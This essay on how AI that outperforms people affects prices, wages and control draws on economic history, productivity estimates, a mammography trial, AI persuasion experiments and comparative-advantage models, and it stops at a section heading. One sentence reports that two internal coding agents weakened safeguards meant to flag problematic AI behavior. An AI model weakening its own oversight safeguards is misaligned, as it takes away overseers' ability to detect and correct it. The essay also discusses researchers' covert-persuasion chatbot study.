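# Machines that outperform people: when this benefits society and when it becomes a risk

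## What "better than humans" means and what the argument claims

Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person. People have feared it for centuries. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she expected it to turn her subjects into beggars. Economists have mostly argued the opposite, that machines make goods cheaper, everyone who buys them gains, and the workers the machines replace move to other work.

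Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question. Earlier machines mainly replaced physical effort and left the thinking to people, but AI systems now translate, analyze data, write software and review documents, as Zeytoon-Nejad notes in *AI and the Economy* (2026). Whether the economists' argument also applies to AI depends on what "better than humans" means and on four claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

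### Three meanings of "better"

"Better than humans" can mean that a machine scores higher than people on a test, that it does the real task to the same standard for less money, or that customers and employers use it instead of a person. None of these guarantees another, but people who forecast mass job loss often infer what will happen to workers directly from what a machine can do.

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme. AI systems have overtaken people on a growing number of them, while the economic effects seem to grow more slowly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) attribute part of this gap to how people build benchmarks. Designers often set the difficulty based on what earlier AI systems could do rather than what people can do, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for the test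 itself. Results also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a programming benchmark that scores AI-written changes to software by the standards of the people who maintain it. On the previous version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 47.5%. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter criteria, and the scores fell to 45.5% and 26.3%, widening the difference between the two models from about 7 points to 19.

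The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the real task. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that professional freelancers had completed, which took a median of 11.5 hours and ranged from architecture to video animation. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to a report in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the best system in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met that standard on 16.1% of the projects it attempted, compared with 2.5% for the best system in October 2025.

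An accepted project could cost more to produce with AI than it is worth. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. A client cannot know beforehand which deliveries will be acceptable, so the cost of failed attempts counts too. If every attempt used its full budget, each accepted project would cost more than $900, before the cost of checking the work. This is a rough upper figure, since many attempts may have cost less. A person still has to do the checking, because automated judges overrated the work of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold.

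The effects of actual use can be seen in markets. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA tracked 49,610 people on the freelance platform Upwork across 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting the market for contracts of $500 or less. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes how this happens: clients who once paid someone for a short translation or a poster now make it themselves with a chatbot and never place an order.

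Such a client need not think that the machine translates better than a professional, only that the result is good enough and costs almost nothing. Use can also lag behind what a machine is able to do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, an OpenAI tool that carries out multi-step work on a user's behalf. Nearly everyone inside OpenAI used it. Adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven, even though outsiders could also get the tool.

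### The terms

A task is one kind of work, such as reading a scan. A job is a set of tasks done by one person, such as a radiologist's. A machine can therefore take over a task without eliminating the job. Economists call this automation, and they use augmentation for cases where a machine helps a person do a task better or faster. The same program can do both. Translation software augments the work of a translator who corrects its drafts, but it automates the task when a client uses it instead of a translator.

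A producer has an absolute advantage when it can produce more or better output than another with the same resources. It has a comparative advantage when it gives up less of other output to make the same thing. The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. For AI, that resource is largely compute, the computing power available to run AI systems. A machine may have an absolute advantage in every task while people keep a comparative advantage in some, just as a surgeon who types faster than a secretary still benefits from employing one.

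Gains from a machine reach people through prices and pay. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid $200 for a translation and gets it for $20 is $180 better off. The real wage is what a worker's pay can buy. The labor share is the fraction of national income paid for work, with the rest going to owners of capital. Real wages and the labor share can move in opposite directions. For example, if goods become much cheaper while owners' incomes grow faster than pay, workers can buy more than before but receive a smaller share of national income.

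### The argument as a chain

The favorable argument consists of four claims:

1. Better machines make output cheaper or better.
2. Users receive most of that gain.
3. Displaced people find other work at good pay.
4. People can still correct or withdraw the machines.

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, described how the first three were supposed to work. The firm that first uses a new machine makes large profits for a time. As rivals adopt the machine, competition pushes the product's price down to its cost of production, so everyone who buys it benefits, including workers. Wages don't fall because the capital that employed the displaced workers still exists, and its owners want to use it. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Some workers must leave the trade,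 but the capital can employ them to make something else, because the desire for comforts and ornaments has no obvious limit.

This account depends on two conditions. Rivals must be able to obtain the machine, or the price will not fall to cost, and the new kinds of production must need people. Ricardo did not discuss the fourth claim, and had little reason to, because the owner of a stocking frame could stop it.

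The three common worries about AI are doubts about particular links in the argument. Displacement, where people lose their work and find only lower-paid work or none, concerns the third link. The worry about unequal gains concerns the second. Zeytoon-Nejad points out that an AI system costs a lot to develop and very little to copy, and that it improves with data and use. Both features favor firms that are already ahead. With few rivals, those firms can hold prices above cost and keep gains that would go to users if there were more competition. Even where prices fall, income may shift from workers to the owners of the machines.

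Loss of control concerns the fourth link. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents, systems that carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior. Good news about one link is not evidence about another. Even with cheap goods and full employment, people might be unable to withdraw the systems behind them, and a displaced translator would still need a new living if people had perfect control over the machines.

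### From Ricardo to Leontief

Ricardo originally thought that machines benefited workers as well as landlords and capitalists. In 1821, he announced that he had changed his mind about workers in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of his book. He still thought that landlords and capitalists gained, but he now thought that replacing labor with machinery was often very harmful to laborers and that their hostility to it was not mere prejudice.

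His example concerns a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays the year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which restores the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessaries. The capitalist is as rich as before and still makes £2,000, but the output of necessaries has halved, and after consuming the profit he has only £5,500 left for wages. An owner who looks only at profit has no reason to object, but the workers he can no longer pay lose their jobs.

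The result depends on Ricardo's assumption that wages come out of a stock of goods already produced. He had also imagined a sudden discovery in wide use, but acknowledged that real inventions arrive gradually and are mostly funded by new savings. He expected cheaper goods to make saving easier, and the new capital to restore the demand for labor in time. He also warned against discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Even with these qualifications, the example is a serious objection to the third claim, because it shows that an invention can profit its owner and harm workers for a time without anyone making a mistake.

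In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes defined technological unemployment as what happens when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. On this definition, a machine that would be harmless if it spread slowly can do harm if it spreads fast. Keynes called this unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought people might then share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week, and he worried more about how they would use their leisure than about how they would pay for it.

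In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They could not do so by 1985, and people have cited the forecast ever since as a warning against excitement about AI. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing. His forecast was about ability, so even if it had come true on time, it would not have shown whether employers would use the machines or what would happen to wages.

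The economist Wassily Leontief argued in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), and in a 1983 chapter reproduced by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), that the previous two centuries were a poor guide to how computers would affect workers. Engines had replaced muscle, which made the human mind more valuable because somebody had to direct increasingly complicated machinery. Computers were now replacing mental work as well. Leontief thought it was as unsound to say that a displaced worker is bound to find work in another industry as to say the same of the horses that tractors had replaced.

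He also answered the objection that lower wages would keep people in work. A farmer could delay buying a tractor by cutting his horses' oats, but tractors kept improving and horses have to eat. Workers, too, need enough pay to live on. The comparison is therefore stronger as an argument about pay than about work, because comparative advantage may always leave people something useful to do but does not ensure that it earns them a living.

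Leontief did not conclude that people would be displaced as horses were, because people "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote." He opposed holding technology back and proposed shorter working hours and payments from outside the labor market. He thought creative imagination was the one human ability that machines could not replace.

### Where machines stand in December 2026

The ability of AI agents is high and very uneven, even across tasks within one laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) covers the company's use of coding agents in its own research. OpenAI estimates that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

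Agents do worse on longer tasks, but they are improving quickly. According to OpenAI figures reported by EconoTimes, in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better agents. EconoTimes also reports that the median researcher surveyed would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents, even though the agents still fail to complete more than half of these tasks without help.

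In October, Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group outside the AI companies, tested AI on work the group does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They held it to the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, it failed at all of them.

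Leontief's exception is now also in doubt. On October 6, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs in a formal language. In OpenAI's November report, researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

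## How better machine performance becomes a gain for users, and for which tasks it does not

### From a cheaper task to a higher real income

Suppose a law firm charges $100 to review a contract, a price that just covers wages, rent and an ordinary profit. Reading the contract for unusual clauses accounts for $40 of that. A machine then does the reading for $20, which lowers the firm's cost to $80 per review.

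If clients can easily switch to rival firms with the same machine, competition pushes the price down to $80 too. A landlord who buys ten reviews a year saves $200. Her income in dollars hasn't changed, but it buys more, so her real income has risen.

How many reviews she buys now depends on how strongly her demand responds to the price. If she buys eleven instead of ten, her spending on them falls from $1,000 to $880, and she has $120 left for other things. If she buys fourteen, her spending rises to $1,120. The extra reviews are new uses, perhaps for leases she would once have signed unread. Each is worth between $80 and $100 to her, since she buys it at the new price but did not at the old one, so the four together add only about $40 to the $200 she saves on the original ten. Most of the gain from a small fall in price comes from things people already bought, but new uses can matter more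 after a very large fall. For example, many people who would never have hired a translator now use a chatbot to read a letter in a foreign language.

Without competition, less of the saving reaches the landlord. In the textbook case of a single seller whose sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, the seller lowers its price by half of any fall in cost, so the landlord would save $10 per review. Customers get more of the saving when they can easily go elsewhere.

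*Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo) argues that customers can easily leave an AI company. A business can change its AI supplier by editing a setting, while someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends there. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading companies can charge. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens (the word fragments used to bill for AI output), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Many customers still paid over twenty times as much for the better model, so the limit is loose, and it would become looser if the cheap models fell further behind. Economists disagree about whether competition will last. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) warns that a few suppliers could become "toll roads",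 while *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects the comparison with railroads.

### How large the gain is for a whole economy

Economists use a simple rule, a version of Hulten's theorem, to add up such savings across an economy:

**productivity gain ≈ affected tasks' share of all costs × average cost saving on those tasks**

In the contract example, the affected task made up 40% of costs and the machine halved its cost, so the total saving was 20%.

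In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) applied this rule to AI. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and assumed that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of the total. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labor cost of a task by about 27%. Labor is only a little more than half of the total cost, so he put the total saving at 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

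Acemoglu thought the true figure would be even lower. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, he distinguished tasks that are easy to learn and have objectively checkable answers from tasks that need judgment about context. The early experiments mostly covered the easy-to-learn kind.

The result is very sensitive to both inputs. The first row below is Acemoglu's calculation, and the others are illustrations.

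| Affected share of costs | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% |

The last row amounts to a little over 1% a year, enough to change living standards noticeably within a generation. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used Acemoglu's framework with a wider range of occupations and estimated a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

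The share of work that AI can affect and the saving on each task are both probably larger now than Acemoglu assumed. The 27% saving came from experiments in which people used early chatbots and writing assistants, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different technology. Neither figure reflects agents that finish hours of work without help, as OpenAI's now often do.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which found that actual deployment of AI agents was below 10% in nearly all business functions. They argue that most organizations have enough intelligence available but lack the authority, data and redesigned procedures to use it. Their example is the $27 billion that the United States spent on digitizing hospital records from 2009. More than a decade later, physicians spent about half their day on those records and a quarter with patients. If other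 businesses adopt AI in a similar way, Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6% may prove closer to the truth than AI's progress would suggest.

The rule covers only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new drugs and faster invention. But it shows why even extraordinary performance can have a limited effect. If machines did 20% of the economy's work perfectly and for free, total costs would fall by 20%. Any further gain would have to come from the other 80%, or from things nobody makes today.

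Productivity data do not yet show which inputs are right. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* describes the optimistic reading. US statisticians revised job growth down by about 403,000 positions while output grew at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter, which implies higher productivity. But spending on AI data centers may account for some of that output growth, whether or not anyone uses AI productively. The running review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* changed its position in March 2026 and now reports signs of AI in the national figures. In September, Fortune (2026) instead attributed the productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic.

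### How much of the gain users keep

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations since the late 1940s. Nearly all the rest went to buyers, mainly through lower prices. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) puts Nordhaus's figure at around 3% and argues that AI shows the same pattern.

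National income statistics miss most of what users gain from a free chatbot, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured it with a survey. In March 2026 they offered each of about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who refused each amount, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50 to do so. Multiplying this by 115 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

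The average gain is very unevenly distributed. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. The 12% who refused even $500 contribute roughly $60 of the $124.50 average, even with their valuations capped at $500 each. The choice was also hypothetical, and people often answer differently when the money is real. The total could therefore be far too high or, because of the cap, too low. It is better evidence that the gain is large and growing than of its exact size.

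Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with the roughly $14 billion these tools earned from consumers worldwide in 2025. On those figures, users keep more than 90% of the total. Collis's slides for Ivey Business School put the share at 93% for 2024.

These shares are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's, because he estimated innovators' extra profits, whereas revenue includes money spent on chips, electricity and staff. Consumer revenue also leaves out what businesses pay. Anthropic alone told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo.

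Nordhaus's estimate also covers half a century, long enough for rivals to copy most inventions, while AI companies are still using investors' money to compete for market position. Anthropic expected its first operating profit in that quarter, about $559 million, and reportedly expected to return to losses later in the year. Some of what users gain today may therefore come from investors, and users would lose it if companies raised prices to cover their costs. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also think that the makers of advanced chips, who have few rivals, are keeping a large part of the value. Users clearly receive most of the measured gain so far, but it is much less certain that they will keep 98% of it.

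### A case in which better performance helps directly

Some gains reach people without any change in price. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

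Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, epocrates reports, so the higher detection rate did not come from more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

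Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm and the women who have them may be treated unnecessarily. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. If AI finds dangerous tumors earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. This 12% difference is not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

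The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it met that standard. AusDoc's headline, that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%", overstates the result. The trial gives good evidence that AI can save radiologists a great deal of time without making screening less safe, but weaker evidence that it prevents missed cancers.

Patients benefit from the saved time only if clinics use it for them, for example to shorten waiting lists. But the task itself does not prevent this benefit, because the patient, the radiologist and the clinic all want to find dangerous tumors, and finding one woman's cancer leaves no one else worse off. Similarly, a family that uses a more accurate hurricane forecast to decide when to leave does not make its neighbors less safe.

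### Persuasion and other contests

In a zero-sum task, one party's gain is another's loss. If one side in a lawsuit gets an AI that argues better than any lawyer, its chance of winning rises and its opponent's falls by the same amount. If both sides get the AI, their chances return to roughly where they started. They may save on legal fees, or they may each file far more pages because the other side does. The public gains if better arguments lead to more accurate judgments, but not from one side becoming better at winning.

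The surveys of consumer surplus cannot separate such uses from others. A job applicant might want $200 to give up AI for a month because rival applicants would still have it. If all of them gave it up, they might be no worse off, yet the surveys would count a $200 benefit for each.

Researchers have measured AI's advantage over people most carefully in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more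 than a conversation on a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

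AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The charity clearly gains from this, but whether charities as a whole gain depends on whether the money would otherwise have gone to another cause.

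Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The participants were also paid to have the conversation as part of a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The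 others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of users in the hidden-persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot for everyone. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned.

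Lack of exposure cannot fully explain the weaker effect. On the researchers' broader scale of attitudes, the hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. Even if all of that came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them was only about a sixth of the open conversation's. A passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument, but an AI that argued at length whenever it could would be easy to notice.

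Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. That conclusion is reasonable for a company that wants to influence its users without their knowledge, but less so for campaigns and fundraisers, who can start conversations openly. The experiment also covered only one policy, which few people have strong feelings about.

### Poor measures, harmful tasks and the case for defenders

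A machine can also do better on the measure people use to judge it without doing better at what they want. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how strongly participants felt that their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A developer who used such ratings to improve a chatbot could end up with one that makes more claims, true or false, and leaves users more satisfied.

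In other cases the task itself does harm. A fraudster who can hold a thousand convincing conversations at once is more productive in the narrow sense, but the victims are worse off. Acemoglu similarly argues that work such as designing algorithms for online manipulation can add to measured national income while making people's lives worse. The growth-accounting rule does not capture this harm because it counts every cheaper task as a saving.

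The main reply is that the same tools also help the other side. In computer security, an AI that finds flaws in software helps an attacker break in, but it also helps the software's maker find them before release. One repair can protect every user, which gives the maker an important advantage, but users take time to install repairs, and an attacker may need only one unprotected machine. Better tools therefore favor defenders most when they get the tools early and can deliver repairs quickly. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff may become less safe even if the software industry as a whole becomes safer.

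Honest persuaders gain too. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation they tested themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. They also note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI could leave people better informed than they are now even if it makes mistakes.

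This reply is weaker than it could be because Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. If true claims persuaded people better, the spread of AI would favor whoever had the better case. Instead, an honest campaign can match a dishonest one that uses the same AI, but its honesty gives it no advantage and leaves it fewer claims to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audiences than on the companies that build the models and the people who use them to persuade.

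## Why people can earn a living even if machines are better at everything, and what limits that wage

Most people live on their pay, and cheaper goods are of little use to someone without an income. The owner of a machine that is better at everything may still gain by paying a person to do some tasks, just as a surgeon may gain by employing a typist who is slower than she is. How much the owner would pay depends on what else the machine could do in the time those tasks would take it.

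### What a person can earn beside a better machine

Suppose an office produces only analyses and letters. In an hour, a machine can produce 100 analyses or 20 letters, and a person can produce 1 of either. The machine has an absolute advantage in both. But it gives up 5 analyses for each letter it writes, while a person gives up only 1. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in letters.

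A machine could do 5 analyses in the time it takes to write a letter, so it is worth paying a person up to 5 analyses for the hour they need to write one. The person won't accept less than 1, because they could do one analysis in that hour themselves. The wage is therefore between 1 and 5 analyses an hour. It reaches 5 when customers want so many letters that machines have to write some too, and it falls to 1 if people can write more letters than anyone wants.

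Adding more machines doesn't lower the ceiling of 5, because each machine could still do 5 analyses in the time it takes to write one letter. The ceiling depends on how good the machine is at letters compared with analyses.

| What the machine makes in an hour | Cost of a machine-written letter | Most a person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 analyses or 20 letters | 5 analyses | 5 analyses |
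| 200 analyses or 40 letters | 5 analyses | 5 analyses |
| 200 analyses or 20 letters | 10 analyses | 10 analyses |
| 100 analyses or 100 letters | 1 analysis | 1 analysis |

The ceiling on the wage rises if the machine improves only at analyses, but falls to 1 if it catches up at letters, which is what people could have made without machines.

### Scarce compute and well-paid work

The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), uses this reasoning to argue that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI could use some amount of compute to provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value. The compute therefore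 goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

Smith claims only that this outcome is possible. It requires a limit on AI that does not also limit people. Compute could be such a limit because human brains don't use it, unlike energy and land, which people also need. Smith thinks compute will stay scarce for reasons other than energy, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

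Many readers replied that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that abundant AI would make society richer, and the extra spending would raise the value of AI's best uses, so compute would always be worth more in those uses than in the work left to people. Chip rental prices offer some evidence for this. In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, an older AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years before, even though newer chips were better and there was far more compute overall. A temporary shortage could also explain the higher price.

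The letters example supports half of Smith's answer. Because compute is scarce, adding machines does not push the wage to zero, but it does not raise the wage above 5 analyses. Smith also expects pay to rise with society's wealth, so that people in a fabulously rich country would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. They would pay that only if a machine could not provide something as good for less, so scarce compute alone does not explain why pay would keep rising.

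### What comparative advantage does not guarantee

People with a comparative advantage may still not earn enough to live on, as Matthew Barnett stresses in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). If food and housing cost 6 analyses for every hour a person can work, someone who earns 5 an hour cannot live on that wage, even with a comparative advantage in letters. Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure that there are as many jobs as people who want them, as Charles Dillon points out in *On comparative advantage and AGI*.

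Hiring a person also takes time and resources that the simple example leaves out. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. He adds that worse workers waste inputs, so nobody would give a delivery van to a human driver if AI drove more safely. In the letters example, an hour of human work saves three minutes of machine time. If a machine needs more than three minutes to brief the person and check the letter, hiring the person isn't worthwhile even for free. If the machine can write 100 letters an hour, the limit is 36 seconds.

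Another objection is that people can quickly make more machines. A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025) says it takes about twenty years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker, but about twenty minutes to start a new AI worker. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million advanced AI agents at once. Since agents can work around the clock, even 33 million could work as many hours as almost 140 million full-time employees. More machines would not lower the ceiling on pay in the example, but they would need land and energy, which people also need.

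Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. In a May 2026 defense of the comparative-advantage argument, Econlib concedes that the floor under wages drops if compute becomes cheap enough. Whether it drops depends on which tasks machines get faster at. If every task needs a tenth of the machine time, the machine can make 1,000 analyses or 200 letters an hour, and a letter still takes as much machine time as 5 analyses. People lose out when machines improve fastest at the tasks people still do.

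### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what happens to wages if compute keeps growing without limit. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who has advised Anthropic on economics. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machinery. It also includes work where people now prefer a human, such as therapy, because he assumes enough extra compute would make up for the missing human touch.

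Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, and its value rises without limit unless the amount of it keeps growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, and its value will still have a limit. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics, but says that the boundary will depend on what people want in the future.

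According to the model, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, including the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage. This is compatible with Ricardo's theory of trade, even though each side specializes in that theory. To see why, suppose customers want only reports, each made of one analysis and one letter, and people can work 1,000 hours in total. With 10 machine-hours, specialization works perfectly. The machines make 1,000 analyses, people write 1,000 letters, and the office sells 1,000 reports.

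Now suppose there are 100 machine-hours. If people and machines each kept to their specialty, the machines would make 10,000 analyses, but there would still be only 1,000 letters, so 9,000 analyses would be useless. The owners do better if the machines also write letters, which raises output to 2,500 reports. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's theory allows for this, since it requires only one of two trading partners to specialize fully. A partner much larger than the other will make both goods.

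From then on, output depends on machine time and human time in a very simple way. A machine needs 3.6 minutes to make a whole report, or about 16.7 reports an hour, and each hour of human letter writing saves a twentieth of a machine-hour:

**reports = 16.7 × (machine-hours + human hours ÷ 20)**

Restrepo proves that in any economy that meets his assumptions, output eventually becomes linear in compute. Before AGI, compute and labor were both necessary, so more of one could make the other more valuable. Afterward, people's work adds to what machines produce, as if the economy had slightly more compute.

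A worker can then earn at most the value of the compute needed to replicate the work. In the example, a person's hour replaces three minutes of machine time, which is worth 0.83 reports. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than this limit, because the owners of compute would automate it if it paid more.

| Machine-hours | Reports | Pay for an hour of human work, in reports | Labor share |
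|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 20 | 1,167 | 0.83 | 71% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.83 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 17,500 | 0.83 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 167,500 | 0.83 | 0.5% |

Pay rises at first and then levels off, while output keeps growing with the number of machines. Labor's share of output therefore tends to zero, even though nobody's pay has fallen. Who receives the other 99.5% of output depends on who owns the compute.

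To show how small the labor share could become, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. All human brains would then contribute a negligible share of the total. These figures are too rough to predict when this might happen. By the same estimates, the world's computers recently matched at most 100,000 brains, which is hard to compare with Epoch AI's tens of millions of agents.

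In an extension of the model, compute also does scientific research. New knowledge makes both machines and people more productive, so Restrepo's formula implies wages keep rising along with technology. Labor's share of income still approaches zero because output grows even faster than wages.

### Whether workers end up better off

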